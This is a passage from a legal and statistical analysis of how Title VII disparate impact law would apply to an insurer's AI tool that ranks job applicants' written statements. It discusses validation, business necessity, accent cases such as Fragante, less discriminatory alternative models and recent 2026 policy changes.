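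Applicants' use of AI is a bigger problem. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants had a language model draft their statements, which raised their scores by one standard deviation and left those scores uncorrelated with job performance. That half would get about 200 of the 252 interviews. Even if the corrected correlation of 0.29 still held for those who wrote without help, the correlation across all 1,000 applicants would fall to about 0.13.

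The insurer might answer that its correspondents use AI too, so it wants people who can get good work out of a model. That would be reasonable to test, but the insurer validated a different test. To rely on this argument, it would have to repeat the study, giving employees and applicants the same program, task and time limit. Alternatively, it could have applicants write under supervision without AI. It could then still rely on the old study, but it would be testing unaided writing, which its staff may seldom do.

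A further objection is that the ranker is really a rough test of general ability. Suppose the 150 employees also take a reasoning test. Their writing scores correlate at 0.50 with their reasoning scores, and their reasoning scores correlate at 0.35 with their performance ratings. A partial correlation estimates how closely writing scores and performance are related among people with the same reasoning score:

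partial r = (0.20 − 0.50 × 0.35) ÷ √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.35²)] = 0.025 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.03

Almost nothing is left. On these figures, good writers get better ratings because they reason better, and their writing adds hardly anything.

This result would badly damage the claim that the statement is a sample of the job, because under *Guardians* an employer needs much more rigorous evidence for such a general ability. The insurer could still rely on the original correlation of 0.20, because a criterion-related study only has to show that a test predicts performance, not why. But the insurer would then be defending a general ability test, as Duke Power and Albemarle did, and a poor one, because the reasoning test predicts performance better.

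### When the model has learned from past decisions

Some vendors would instead train a model on the insurer's own hiring records and offer as proof how accurately it predicts which applicants the recruiters chose. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. If the recruiters interviewed 252 of every 1,000 applicants, a program that rejected everyone would be right 74.8% of the time, so 90% is less impressive than it sounds.

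The vendor's accuracy figure also measures agreement with recruiters, not the quality of the letters. If the recruiters disliked foreign phrasing, the figure would be evidence for the applicant. Alcorn lists claims of predictive accuracy among the ways AI distorts the meaning of business necessity.

In the best-known example, a team at Amazon built a program in 2014 to find the best applicants from their resumes. The team trained it on the company's employees from the previous ten years, most of whom were men. Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020) recount in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* that the program gave lower scores to resumes that mentioned a women's college. Amazon dropped the program, and the public learned of it only through Reuters.

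A model can learn the wrong criteria from hiring records even when the recruiters were fair. Borhani (2025) points out in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* that hiring databases often leave out the experience and skills that managers considered. A model trained on such a database has to predict the managers' decisions from whatever information remains. If the insurer's recruiters chose people for their experience with claims, but the database held only their statements, the model would favor phrases that experienced people happened to use.

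The insurer's best reply is that its recruiters were good at their job, so copying them is sensible. It would have to prove that, and it could check whether the hires they rated highest went on to write the best letters, although it would learn nothing about the people they rejected. But if the company has good data on the quality of employees' letters, it can train the model to predict that instead, and no longer needs the recruiters' opinions.

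Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, explain why a court can examine this choice more easily in a model than in a person. They distinguish the program that scores applicants (the screener) from the program that builds it (the trainer). Someone has to give the trainer an outcome to predict, so a judge can ask whether that outcome was appropriate. A recruiter, by contrast, may not know why she preferred one applicant to another. This also helps an employer that chose an appropriate outcome, because it can prove what it was trying to predict if someone kept the records.

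### Ranking or a minimum

Suppose the insurer has persuaded the judge that its score predicts good work. It still has to explain why it ranked applicants instead of rejecting only those who could not write an acceptable letter. Its best argument is arithmetical. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 25.2% of applicants score on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and their expected job performance is:

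0.29 × 1.27 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations above the average applicant's

The average interviewee would then be a better correspondent than about 64% of all applicants. If the insurer instead rejected the lowest-scoring fifth and chose 252 of the rest at random, the average interviewee would be better than only about 54% of all applicants, a gain of about 0.10 standard deviations. An employer that pays for 252 interviews has an interest in the larger gain, and *Griggs* does not require it to settle for merely adequate applicants.

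Ranking produces the larger gain, but it selects applicants from group B at a lower rate. On the same assumptions, the minimum and lottery would give an impact ratio of about 0.87 instead of 0.60, so the Uniform Guidelines would require evidence that supports ranking in particular. The gain would also shrink by more than half in the example where half of the applicants used AI.

The arithmetic also assumes that each extra point on the score is worth as much as the last. That may not be true of writing, since making a clear letter more elegant may add nothing. The insurer could check by sorting its 150 employees into fifths by score and comparing their performance. If performance rose from the bottom fifth to the middle and then levelled off, the data would support a minimum score and weaken the case for ranking applicants.

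The insurer's study is too small to show whether the scores justify ranking applicants or only setting a minimum. With a correlation of 0.20, the top fifth should outperform the next fifth by about 0.17 standard deviations, but with 30 people in each group the margin of error is about 0.5. The results would fit either use about equally well, and the insurer has the burden of persuasion. A judge in a circuit that follows *Craig* might accept the overall correlation as enough to justify the ranker in general, but a careful judge would want more evidence before letting the company reject someone for a score just below the cut-off. The insurer could get that evidence by studying more employees, perhaps jointly with other insurers whose correspondents do the same work.

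### The same score for an engineer and a warehouse picker

Suppose the insurer also runs a warehouse for salvaged goods and old paper files, and uses the ranker to choose pickers because it finds the tool convenient. Pickers find items on the shelves, scan them and load them onto carts. They read labels and safety notices, and occasionally write a line or two about a damaged item.

The defence fails on the first two parts because the job involves hardly any writing and nothing like a personal statement. The insurer could argue that pickers must be able to read safety notices. That might justify a short reading test based on those notices, but not scoring applicants on their prose.

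The company's only remaining argument is that writing quality correlates with picking accuracy. Careful people may write better statements and also make fewer picking mistakes, so a criterion-related study of enough pickers might find a real link that could, in principle, justify the ranker. But the link would be weak and would disappear among applicants who used AI. Having applicants pick 20 items and counting their errors would measure the same quality far better. A judge would have good reason to see the ranker as a repeat of Duke Power's mistake.

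Software engineers are a harder case. The insurer's engineers write documentation that tells colleagues how a program works and how to change it safely. Bad documentation can waste days of other people's work, so the company needs engineers who can explain things. But documentation might be only a tenth of the job, with code making up the rest.

Even an excellent test of documentation would then say little about who is a good engineer. Suppose the score correlates at 0.40 with the quality of someone's documentation, twice the correlation in the correspondents' study, and not at all with the quality of her code. If the two qualities are unrelated and vary equally, and the insurer weights them 10 to 90, the correlation with overall performance is:

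r = (0.10 × 0.40) ÷ √(0.10² + 0.90²) ≈ 0.04

The insurer would need to study about 2,000 engineers for a correlation that small to be statistically significant. Ranking engineers mainly by writing would deny many good programmers an interview for very little benefit.

The insurer could still test writing in a way that fits the job. It might ask applicants to write a short explanation of a piece of code for a colleague, then either set a minimum score or count the result as a tenth of a broader score. Either approach would be much easier to defend than ranking applicants by writing quality, though the insurer would need to find out how much of the documentation its engineers still write themselves.

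| | Claims correspondent | Software engineer | Warehouse picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in the job | Most of the day | About a tenth of the work | An occasional note |
| Match with a personal statement | Partial | Poor | None |
| Evidence that higher scorers do better work | Weak, but a better study might strengthen it | Too faint to detect for the job as a whole | At most an indirect link through carefulness |
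| Use of a writing score that a court might accept | A minimum, or a ranking with better evidence | A minimum or a small part of a broader score, using a technical exercise | None |

### Fragante and language requirements

A ranker that marks down unidiomatic English also raises the question of national origin discrimination, which courts have mostly considered in cases about speech. Title VII protects national origin and does not mention language, but a person's accent or phrasing often shows where she comes from. An employer may require fluent English where it is essential to doing the job effectively, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Say What?*, a guide to managing employees with foreign accents.

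The leading case on accents is the Ninth Circuit's *Manuel T. Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989). Manuel Fragante, a retired Philippine army officer who had emigrated to Hawaii, applied to be a clerk in Honolulu's vehicle licensing office. He came first of 721 people on a written exam that covered word usage, grammar and spelling. Two officials then interviewed him for 10 to 15 minutes, found his accent hard to understand, and gave the two vacancies to other people.

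The interview was poor by the standards of a validation study. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's decision in *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1987), the officials had no written questions, and an industrial psychologist called their rating sheet seriously flawed. The trial judge largely agreed that the process was flawed but ruled for the city because the clerks spent their days explaining rules to hundreds of people, many of them angry, across a counter or over the telephone.

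The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling. It said that an employer may reject someone for an accent only when the accent "interferes materially with job performance", and told trial judges to examine such explanations very closely because employers could easily use them to hide discrimination. Among the earlier cases it contrasted, a New York hotel had lawfully refused to move a Dominican chambermaid to the front desk because she could not make herself understood in English, while the University of Oklahoma had unlawfully denied a man with a noticeable Filipino accent a job supervising a dental laboratory, where his accent did not affect the work. The law firm Snell & Wilmer concludes that courts treat an accent as a stand-in for national origin when the accent is unrelated to a legitimate feature of the job.

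*Fragante* helps the insurer most against a claim of intentional discrimination. The company can cite it to show that an honest assessment of an applicant's English is a legitimate reason for a hiring decision when the job depends on English. The decision also lets an employer prefer a better communicator to an adequate one, since Fragante met the minimum but lost to two people whom the interviewers understood more easily.

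The case helps an employer much less against a disparate impact claim, because Fragante did not bring one, and the city never had to prove that its interview predicted how well clerks would do. The trial judge called the city's policy a "business necessity", and the Ninth Circuit wrote that the city had acted from "reasonable business necessity", but both courts were deciding only whether the city had discriminated on purpose. An employer that quotes those words as if they described the modern defence is confusing disparate treatment with disparate impact.

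The reasoning about accents also applies only partly to written style. A customer at a counter has to understand a clerk immediately, but can read a letter twice. A company can have someone check a letter before it goes out, or have a program correct the grammar in seconds. Writing can even remove the difficulty an accent causes. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports on a Nigerian-born technology worker at the US Capitol whose supervisor allegedly said he was glad to hear from the worker by email because he could not understand him when he spoke. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the worker's claim over a missed promotion go to trial.

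By analogy with *Fragante*, the insurer could defend marking down errors that make a letter ambiguous or hard to follow. It could not easily defend marking down a phrase merely because a native speaker would have chosen a different one. The interviewers in Honolulu had at least tried to understand Fragante and struggled. A ranker produces a score without anyone finding out whether a reader would struggle. (A ranker that looked only for correct English would probably have placed Fragante near the top.)

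Critics think courts accept employers' claims about accents too readily. Mari Matsuda, a law professor who helped represent Fragante on appeal, made this argument in an influential article, and Dimapasoc (2024) finds that the problem persists. The evidence in *Fragante* partly supports them. A linguist testified that listeners tend to stop listening when they hear a Filipino accent, which means part of the difficulty may have come from the interviewers. Volunteers who read the insurer's letters could have similar prejudices, so the company should test what they understood rather than ask which letters they liked.

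Applicants can expect less federal help with such claims. The EEOC's 1980 guidelines define national-origin discrimination to include rejecting someone for the linguistic characteristics of a national group. The agency plans to rescind them but had not done so as of late August 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In June the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that moves away from disparate impact, and it now emphasizes discrimination against Americans and English speakers. Ogletree Deakins notes that fourteen states have said they will keep enforcing disparate impact law.

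### Records to keep before using the ranker

Title VII does not require an employer to validate a hiring tool before using it, but an employer that waits may find that the vendor has replaced the model and that nobody remembers why the company chose the cut-off. Before it ranks anyone, the insurer should have:

- a dated job analysis for each post, which rates the importance of each writing task and identifies those that staff do with AI
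- the ranker's rubric or instructions, its training data and the outcome it predicts, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to preserve
- a working copy of the exact version it will use, or a contract that obliges the vendor to keep one
- the validation study with its raw data, the instructions to supervisors, the results for each group and any analyses that came out badly
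- a memo explaining why it will rank applicants, how it chose the number of interviews and what other methods it considered
- the vendor's written answer on whether the tool selects some groups at lower rates, although the EEOC warned that an employer can still be liable if that answer is wrong
- a system for saving every applicant's statement, score and result, and the model version that produced the score

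The insurer should update these records whenever the vendor changes the model materially. Alcorn proposes requiring a new audit at that point.

The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation documents and selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, but it must first go through public comment. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep the records anyway, because Title VII's disparate impact provisions will remain and a court may penalize a company that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit.

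The firm also suggests that employers analyze their hiring data through lawyers, so that the results stay confidential. That may suit an early check for disparities, but it works poorly for a validation study, because if the insurer wants to prove in court that its ranker predicts good work, it will generally have to let the applicant's expert see the study and its data.

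## Less discriminatory alternatives to a justified practice

Even if an employer proves business necessity, an applicant wins under § 2000e-2(k) if she shows that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. This third step has historically been hard to win. *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (King and Wang, 2023) found that courts have refused the alternatives that plaintiffs proposed and approved ones that employers had adopted as voluntary affirmative action plans. Hiring software could make the step easier, because an expert can run a second scoring model on the same applicants and compare the results.

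### What the applicant has to prove

Congress did not define what counts as an alternative practice. It told courts to apply the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law was unclear on that date too. *Albemarle* had mentioned alternatives only in passing. In *Watson*, four justices had written that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters. A majority adopted that view in *Wards Cove*, the decision Congress was rejecting.

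Lower courts have since asked for an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Courts have rejected expensive alternatives, particularly when it was doubtful that they would reduce the disparity. But in *Lorillard*, the tobacco company case, the court accepted that ending discrimination may involve some extra administrative cost. The invented insurer probably could not reject a better scoring method just because it costs a few thousand dollars to set up, but it could reject a proposal to interview all 1,000 applicants.

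An applicant who proposes no alternative loses, as the Fourth Circuit's *Bomar v. Board of Education of Harford County* (2026) shows. A Maryland school district with a budget deficit made its assistant principals reapply for their jobs. School principals scored the applicants' recorded and written answers and listed the people they wanted. The district received 101 applications and turned down 13 people, including four of the five Black women. Those four sued. The court assumed that the process had a disparate impact but ruled for the district without a trial because the women had offered no alternative that would still give principals a say.

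*Bomar* is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The court said only this about business necessity: the school board had "put forward evidence" of its needs. That phrase describes a burden of production, but the statute also gives the employer the burden of persuasion.

### Boston's hair drug test

The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016) provides an example of a good proposal for an alternative. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them police officers, had tested positive for cocaine on the city's hair test and denied using the drug. Their experts testified that hair can pick up cocaine from the environment, and that Black hair is more likely to absorb it, especially after certain cosmetic treatments. The court accepted that the test was consistent with business necessity because it correctly cleared nearly everyone.

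The officers proposed that Boston keep the hair test but give anyone who tested positive a series of random urine tests, and discipline only those who failed one. A urine test can detect cocaine for about two days after use, and a hair test for up to ninety, so frequent urine tests for the whole force might have been too expensive. Testing only the few who had positive hair tests would have cost far less.

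The court held that a jury could find this combination equally effective, mainly because Boston already trusted, and was willing to pay for, urine tests of officers who had tested positive. Those officers could keep their jobs if they admitted drug use, served a 45-day suspension, went through rehabilitation and took random urine tests for three years.

Boston also argued that the officers needed a large new statistical study to prove that their method would have less disparate impact. The court disagreed because the reduction is sometimes obvious. If an employer selects people by height, a coin flip would plainly exclude fewer women. Likewise, if the hair test produced false positives for some Black officers and the urine tests cleared them, Boston would have disciplined fewer Black officers. The insurer's applicant could make the same argument for a lottery, but she would have to run a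 different scoring model to show that it had less disparate impact.

### When an employer "refuses"

The First Circuit found the word "refuses" hard to interpret. If an employer refuses an alternative only when it knows the alternative would work and do less harm, an applicant would in effect have to prove intentional discrimination, which a disparate impact claim does not require. The Justice Department favored a similar reading of "refuses" in its 2026 opinion. The court also questioned whether someone must propose the alternative, or whether it is enough that the employer could have picked it from options it knew about.

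Neither side had argued these points, so the court followed the Seventh Circuit "by default". Under that approach, a plaintiff must show a workable alternative that the employer had an opportunity to adopt. The officers' expert had proposed the combined test in an affidavit dated 3 June 2003, so only officers whom Boston selected for discipline after it received the affidavit could win.

This timing rule is a serious obstacle for job applicants, who often learn about a scoring tool only after it has rejected them. If the insurer's applicant first proposes another score in her lawsuit, the company can answer that it hadn't refused any alternative when it rejected her. Her case is much stronger if the vendor offered two scoring methods and the company chose the one with the larger disparity. The rule also gives employers a reason not to ask about alternatives.

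### Equally accurate models with different results

Model multiplicity means that many models can predict the same outcome about equally well while making different predictions about individuals. This happens because models that make the same number of mistakes can make them about different people.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 50 from each of two groups, and 20 people in each group would do it well. Two invented models each select 40 applicants:

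| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates selected, group A | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Weak candidates selected, group A | 10 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Good candidates selected, group B | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Weak candidates selected, group B | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 0.33 | 1.00 |

If Models X and Y are equally accurate but Model Y produces less disparity, an employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer Model Y. An applicant who found Model Y could argue that Model X's additional disparity served no purpose.

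Black and colleagues describe a real search for a less discriminatory model. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. By trying different combinations of input features and training settings, it then found several models with a smaller disparity whose accuracy was within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and the two sides never agreed on how to decide whether two models perform equally well. The work took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

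Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that a developer who deliberately looks for the fairest of many similarly accurate models does much better than one who picks at random. But they also proved a result that helps employers: with enough data, the average model within an allowed loss of accuracy loses the full amount allowed. An employer that accepts models up to two percentage points less accurate should therefore expect to lose about two points, unless it also searches for accuracy.

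### Mathematical limits on the search

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that good figures on existing data cannot prove that an alternative works. If no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of data and has no disparity on another. For example, an expert could write a program that recognizes the statements of the insurer's 150 employees, gives each the right score, and randomly picks the same share of each group from the 1,000 applicants. The program would have better figures than the ranker, but it would be useless for hiring because it picks applicants at random.

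They therefore propose that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably project that, on new people, it will be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to be suspicious of an alternative much more complex than the original, because complex models can more easily memorize their training data. It should also be careful about hindsight, because if two models looked the same when the employer chose between them, an expert who has seen the later applicants can pick whichever turned out better. Laufer and colleagues think the earlier data are the fairer basis for deciding whether the employer did wrong, while all the data are useful for deciding what it should do next.

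Their next result answers employers who say that a smaller disparity must cost accuracy. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good candidates it selects, minus λ times the share of weak candidates it selects, where λ is the relative cost of choosing weak candidates. A rule with no disparity and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the original model's usefulness is no higher than:

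U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and weak candidates, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of good candidates in each group, with group 1 having the higher share. Suppose 40% of the insurer's group A and 30% of group B would be good correspondents, and λ is 1. Then there are 360 good candidates and 640 weak ones:

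U* = 1 − min(600/360, 400/640) × 0.10 = 1 − 0.0625 ≈ 0.94

A correlation of 0.29 between scores and performance gives the ranker a usefulness of only about 0.16, far too low for the company to claim that equal selection rates are mathematically impossible without a loss. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it, because it assumes advance knowledge of how every candidate would perform. It also doesn't hold the number of interviews constant.

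Finding the best alternative is hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also proved that someone with full information can efficiently find a rule as close to the best as they like. If the law ignores tiny improvements, then, an employer can't use this difficulty as much of an excuse.

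The gains in their experiments were more modest. They trained thousands of models on two public data sets and simulated a developer who tries 100 and keeps the one with the smallest disparity. When the models predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, this selection reduced the gap in selection rates on new data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. The chosen model's usefulness rose in some tests and fell in others. On a smaller set of credit data, the search made no reliable difference.

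Even in the income tests, the chosen model had the smallest disparity on new data only 30% to 73% of the time. An employer searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing employers for that.

### Who should do the searching

Black and colleagues argue that employers should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. Employers already have the data and test many versions of a model, so comparing the disparities each version produces would add little work. Black and colleagues would make a reasonable search part of proving business necessity, because a disparity is hardly necessary if an equally accurate model would have reduced it. An applicant could still propose an alternative the employer missed.

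The argument for making employers address alternatives has some legal support, but it is stronger as policy than as law. *Lorillard* required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, the Uniform Guidelines call for a reasonable search for alternatives during a validation study, and the Eighth Circuit treated alternatives as part of Dial's burden in the sausage factory case. But the 1991 act explicitly makes the applicant prove the alternative, and the federal government plans to rescind the guidelines.

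Critics of a duty to search object that the search would have no clear end. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. The developer sets the cost of training another model and the value of reducing the disparity, and stops when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost. If another model costs $100 and the company values each percentage point of reduction at $10,000, it stops when it expects to gain less than 0.01 points. In tests on credit and housing data, further gains became tiny after about 60 models or fewer. A company could still stop early by placing a low value on reducing the disparity, so a court would have to examine that choice. The rule covers only repeated runs of one training process. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues for comparing different types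 of model as well.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, think existing law suits algorithms, because an expert can remove a feature, retrain the model and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a manager's judgment. They think plaintiffs lack the data to use that law, and would require employers to report outcomes by group. *Jones* suggests that they are too optimistic about the law, since an applicant can find an excellent alternative and still lose because she proposed it too late. But they are right about the data, because straightforward ways of finding an alternative require access to the model or much of its training data, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes. An applicant usually has neither until a judge orders the employer to hand them over.

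### The insurer's alternative score

Suppose the insurer's vendor also offers a clarity score that ignores grammar and idiom and measures only whether a reader can follow the statement and whether its facts match the applicant's work history. The applicant's expert uses it to score the same 1,000 statements and again takes the top 252. The list now has 162 people from group A (27%) and 90 from group B (22.5%).

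impact ratio = 0.225 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.83

z = (0.27 − 0.225) ÷ 0.028 ≈ 1.6

The original list had 72 people from group B and an impact ratio of 0.60. The new ratio passes the four-fifths rule, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The applicant's alternative only has to reduce the disparity, not eliminate it.

It is harder to tell whether the clarity score is equally effective. Among the 150 employees in the insurer's study, it correlates with performance at 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the original score. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so the study can't reliably detect a difference of 0.01, though the company could still cite it. The difference would also hardly matter in practice. After the same correction for range restriction, the average interviewee chosen with the clarity score would be 0.35 standard deviations better than the average applicant,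 compared with 0.37 for the original score.

That does not prove the two scores are equal. Because both were tested on the same employees, an expert should estimate the difference directly. If the scores correlate at 0.80, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.09 to 0.11. The clarity score could therefore be somewhat better than the original or less than half as good. To rule out a loss of more than 0.05, the expert would need about 900 employees.

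The Upstart monitor's approach would favor the applicant, since 0.19 is well within the uncertainty around 0.20. But the interval around the insurer's own correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.35, so if the approach were applied strictly, even a score with a correlation of 0.05 would count as equivalent. A less precise study by the employer would widen the interval and let more alternatives pass.

The burden of persuasion could decide the case. The applicant must show that the clarity score is more likely than not to be equally effective, so she loses if the judge thinks the odds are even. Her best evidence is the nearly identical result from the company's own study. She can add that claims letters have to be clear and correct, but customers have little need for idiomatic English. A judge who accepted a correlation of 0.20 from 150 people as proof of business necessity could hardly dismiss 0.19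 from the same people as too uncertain. The applicant probably has the better argument on effectiveness, but she would still have to show that the company knew about the clarity score, or could have used it, when it rejected her.

### Other ways to choose interviewees

| Alternative | Effect on group B | Effectiveness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity score | Impact ratio of 0.83 | Almost the same correlation, and little extra cost |
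| Pass mark, then a lottery | Impact ratio of about 0.87 | Cheap, but most of the gain from ranking disappears |
| Letter based on an invented claim file | Unknown until someone tries it | Probably a better test of the job, but it needs a new study |
| Trained people reading every statement | Unknown, and possibly worse | About 83 hours at five minutes each |

Setting a pass mark and choosing by lottery among the applicants who meet it would reduce the disparity most reliably. If the insurer has justified ranking applicants, however, this method is not as effective as ranking. If the insurer has not justified ranking, the applicant does not need to show that an alternative exists.

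The claim-file letter is probably the best test, but an applicant would struggle to prove that in court because the test has no results yet. She also cannot assume that human readers would be fairer to non-native writers, and their decisions are harder to check.

She could propose following an inexpensive screen with a closer review, as the officers did in *Jones*. The insurer could interview the 150 highest scorers, then have trained readers judge the next 300 statements for clarity and choose the remaining 102 interviewees. Reading those statements at five minutes each would take 25 hours. The comparison with *Jones* is imperfect because Boston could clear one officer without punishing another, while the insurer has a limited number of interviews, so giving one to an applicant means another goes without.

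### Adjusting scores and discarding results

Interviewing the top 25.2% of each group, 151 people from group A and 101 from group B, would remove the disparity completely, but Title VII forbids it. Under § 2000e-2(l), an employer may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Adding five points to every group B score would also be unlawful, and using a model that takes national origin as an input to produce the same effect very probably would be too. Ignoring grammar in everyone's statement is different because the same rule applies to each applicant.

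Changing a test after seeing the results is also legally risky. In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that New Haven could discard its firefighters' exam results only if it had a strong basis in evidence to believe that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

The city suggested alternatives but offered little evidence to support them. The written exam counted for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%, and a 30/70 split would have made some black candidates eligible for promotion. The Court replied that nobody had shown the 30/70 weighting to be equally valid. It also rejected grouping similar scores after the exams, because doing so to help minority candidates would violate the ban on race-based adjustments.

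The insurer would face the same problem if it replaced its interview list because group B had done badly. People in group A who lost their interviews could sue for disparate treatment. The company would have more evidence than New Haven did, including a validation result for the alternative, but the two correlations are uncertain, so it is hard to say whether that evidence is a strong basis. It would be safer to keep the promised interviews and also invite everyone else on the clarity list. Nobody would lose an interview, and if the two lists had 168 people in common, the company would hold 336 interviews instead of 252.

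### Choosing a model for its lower impact

Lawyers disagree about whether an employer may compare models before using them and choose one partly because it has less disparate impact. Those who think this is legal can cite *Ricci*, where the Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. At that stage, no applicant has earned a score that the employer could take away. Black and colleagues add that choosing a model, unlike the admissions preferences that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, is not a decision about any individual's race. They concede that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns.

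*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a school admissions case, offers some support. The Fourth Circuit upheld a race-neutral change to admissions at a selective public high school in Virginia, finding neither a disparate impact on Asian American applicants nor an intent to discriminate against them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, over a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito. In June 2026 the Association for Education Fairness (2026) asked the Court to decide whether people who say a school district chose neutral criteria for a racial purpose must first show a disparate impact.

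The opposing argument is that if an employer picks a model because it will select more people from one group, the employer has arguably acted "because of" race or national origin, which is how *Feeney* defined discriminatory purpose. Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* raised a similar objection to disparate impact law as a whole.

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, think courts could extend this reasoning to an employer that retrains a model, or accepts a less accurate one, to narrow a racial gap. They point to *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the use of race in drawing voting districts and focused on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. They argue that if Congress's clear instruction to consider effects in voting law could not justify race-conscious action,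 Title VII's may not either. They regret this possibility and do not recommend it. *Callais* did not concern employment, and they accept that *Ricci* may cover only tests that people have already taken, often after months of preparation.

Under current law, the argument for allowing the choice is stronger when the employer makes it in advance, the models perform about equally well, and the same scoring applies to everyone. It is weakest when an employer knowingly gives up accuracy only to change the racial balance. Even without the disparity, the insurer would have a good reason to use the clarity score in its next round of hiring, because the score leaves out something the job does not require.

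The uncertainty discourages employers from checking their tools. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for disparate impact. But applicants can still sue an employer that stops checking, and the employer may have no comparison of its own to answer their expert.

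## Whether a rational business purpose is enough

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in an opinion on 9 June 2026 that any rational business purpose can justify a hiring tool. Under that standard, employers would rarely lose a disparate impact case. The opinion has left employers unsure whether to keep checking their tools. The office relied mainly on the Constitution, arguing that a defence that is hard to meet pushes employers to hire by race, because the safest way to avoid a lawsuit is to have no disparity at all. It based this argument largely on one justice's concurrence and on two Supreme Court decisions about housing and voting.

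### Scalia's warning in Ricci

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's 2009 ruling for the New Haven firefighters, but he wrote in a solo concurrence that the ruling "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court would have to decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional.

He reasoned that because the federal government may not discriminate by race, it may not make employers do so either. He thought disparate impact law does this, because an employer that wants to avoid liability has to look at the racial results of its practices and make decisions based on them. He thought the problem remained even though Title VII does not require quotas, because an employer that designed its hiring practices to reach an unannounced quota would still be discriminating on purpose. A law that compelled this would seem to violate equal protection.

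Scalia saw one possible way to save the law, by treating a disparity as evidence that helps "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but he doubted that the statute could fairly be read that way. He noted that it gives no defence to an employer that merely acted in good faith, and perhaps none even to one whose hiring standards were also "entirely reasonable". For this he cited Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent, which described business necessity as a demanding defence. The Office of Legal Counsel adopted his idea of an evidentiary tool and answered his doubt by declaring the defence easy to meet. Scalia's concurrence therefore supports the office's constitutional argument but weakens its reading of the statute.

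Ginsburg denied that the two prohibitions conflicted. In a passage that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Disparate Treatment and Equal Protection* (2009) reproduces, she called them "twin pillars" with the same objectives. Scalia's argument is weakest where it moves from looking at racial results to making decisions by race. An employer that finds a disparity can keep its test and prove that the test is job related. Otherwise, it can switch to a better test and apply it to everyone. Scalia's worry is more serious when validation costs much more than quietly balancing the numbers.

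### The safeguards in Inclusive Communities

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), decided six years after *Ricci*, the Supreme Court held five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had alleged that the state gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in black neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court also limited disparate impact claims, imposing what SCOTUSblog called "potentially important restrictions".

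Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. He therefore held plaintiffs to a "robust causality requirement" and said defendants needed leeway to explain the valid interests their policies served. In his view, the law should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", a phrase from *Griggs*.

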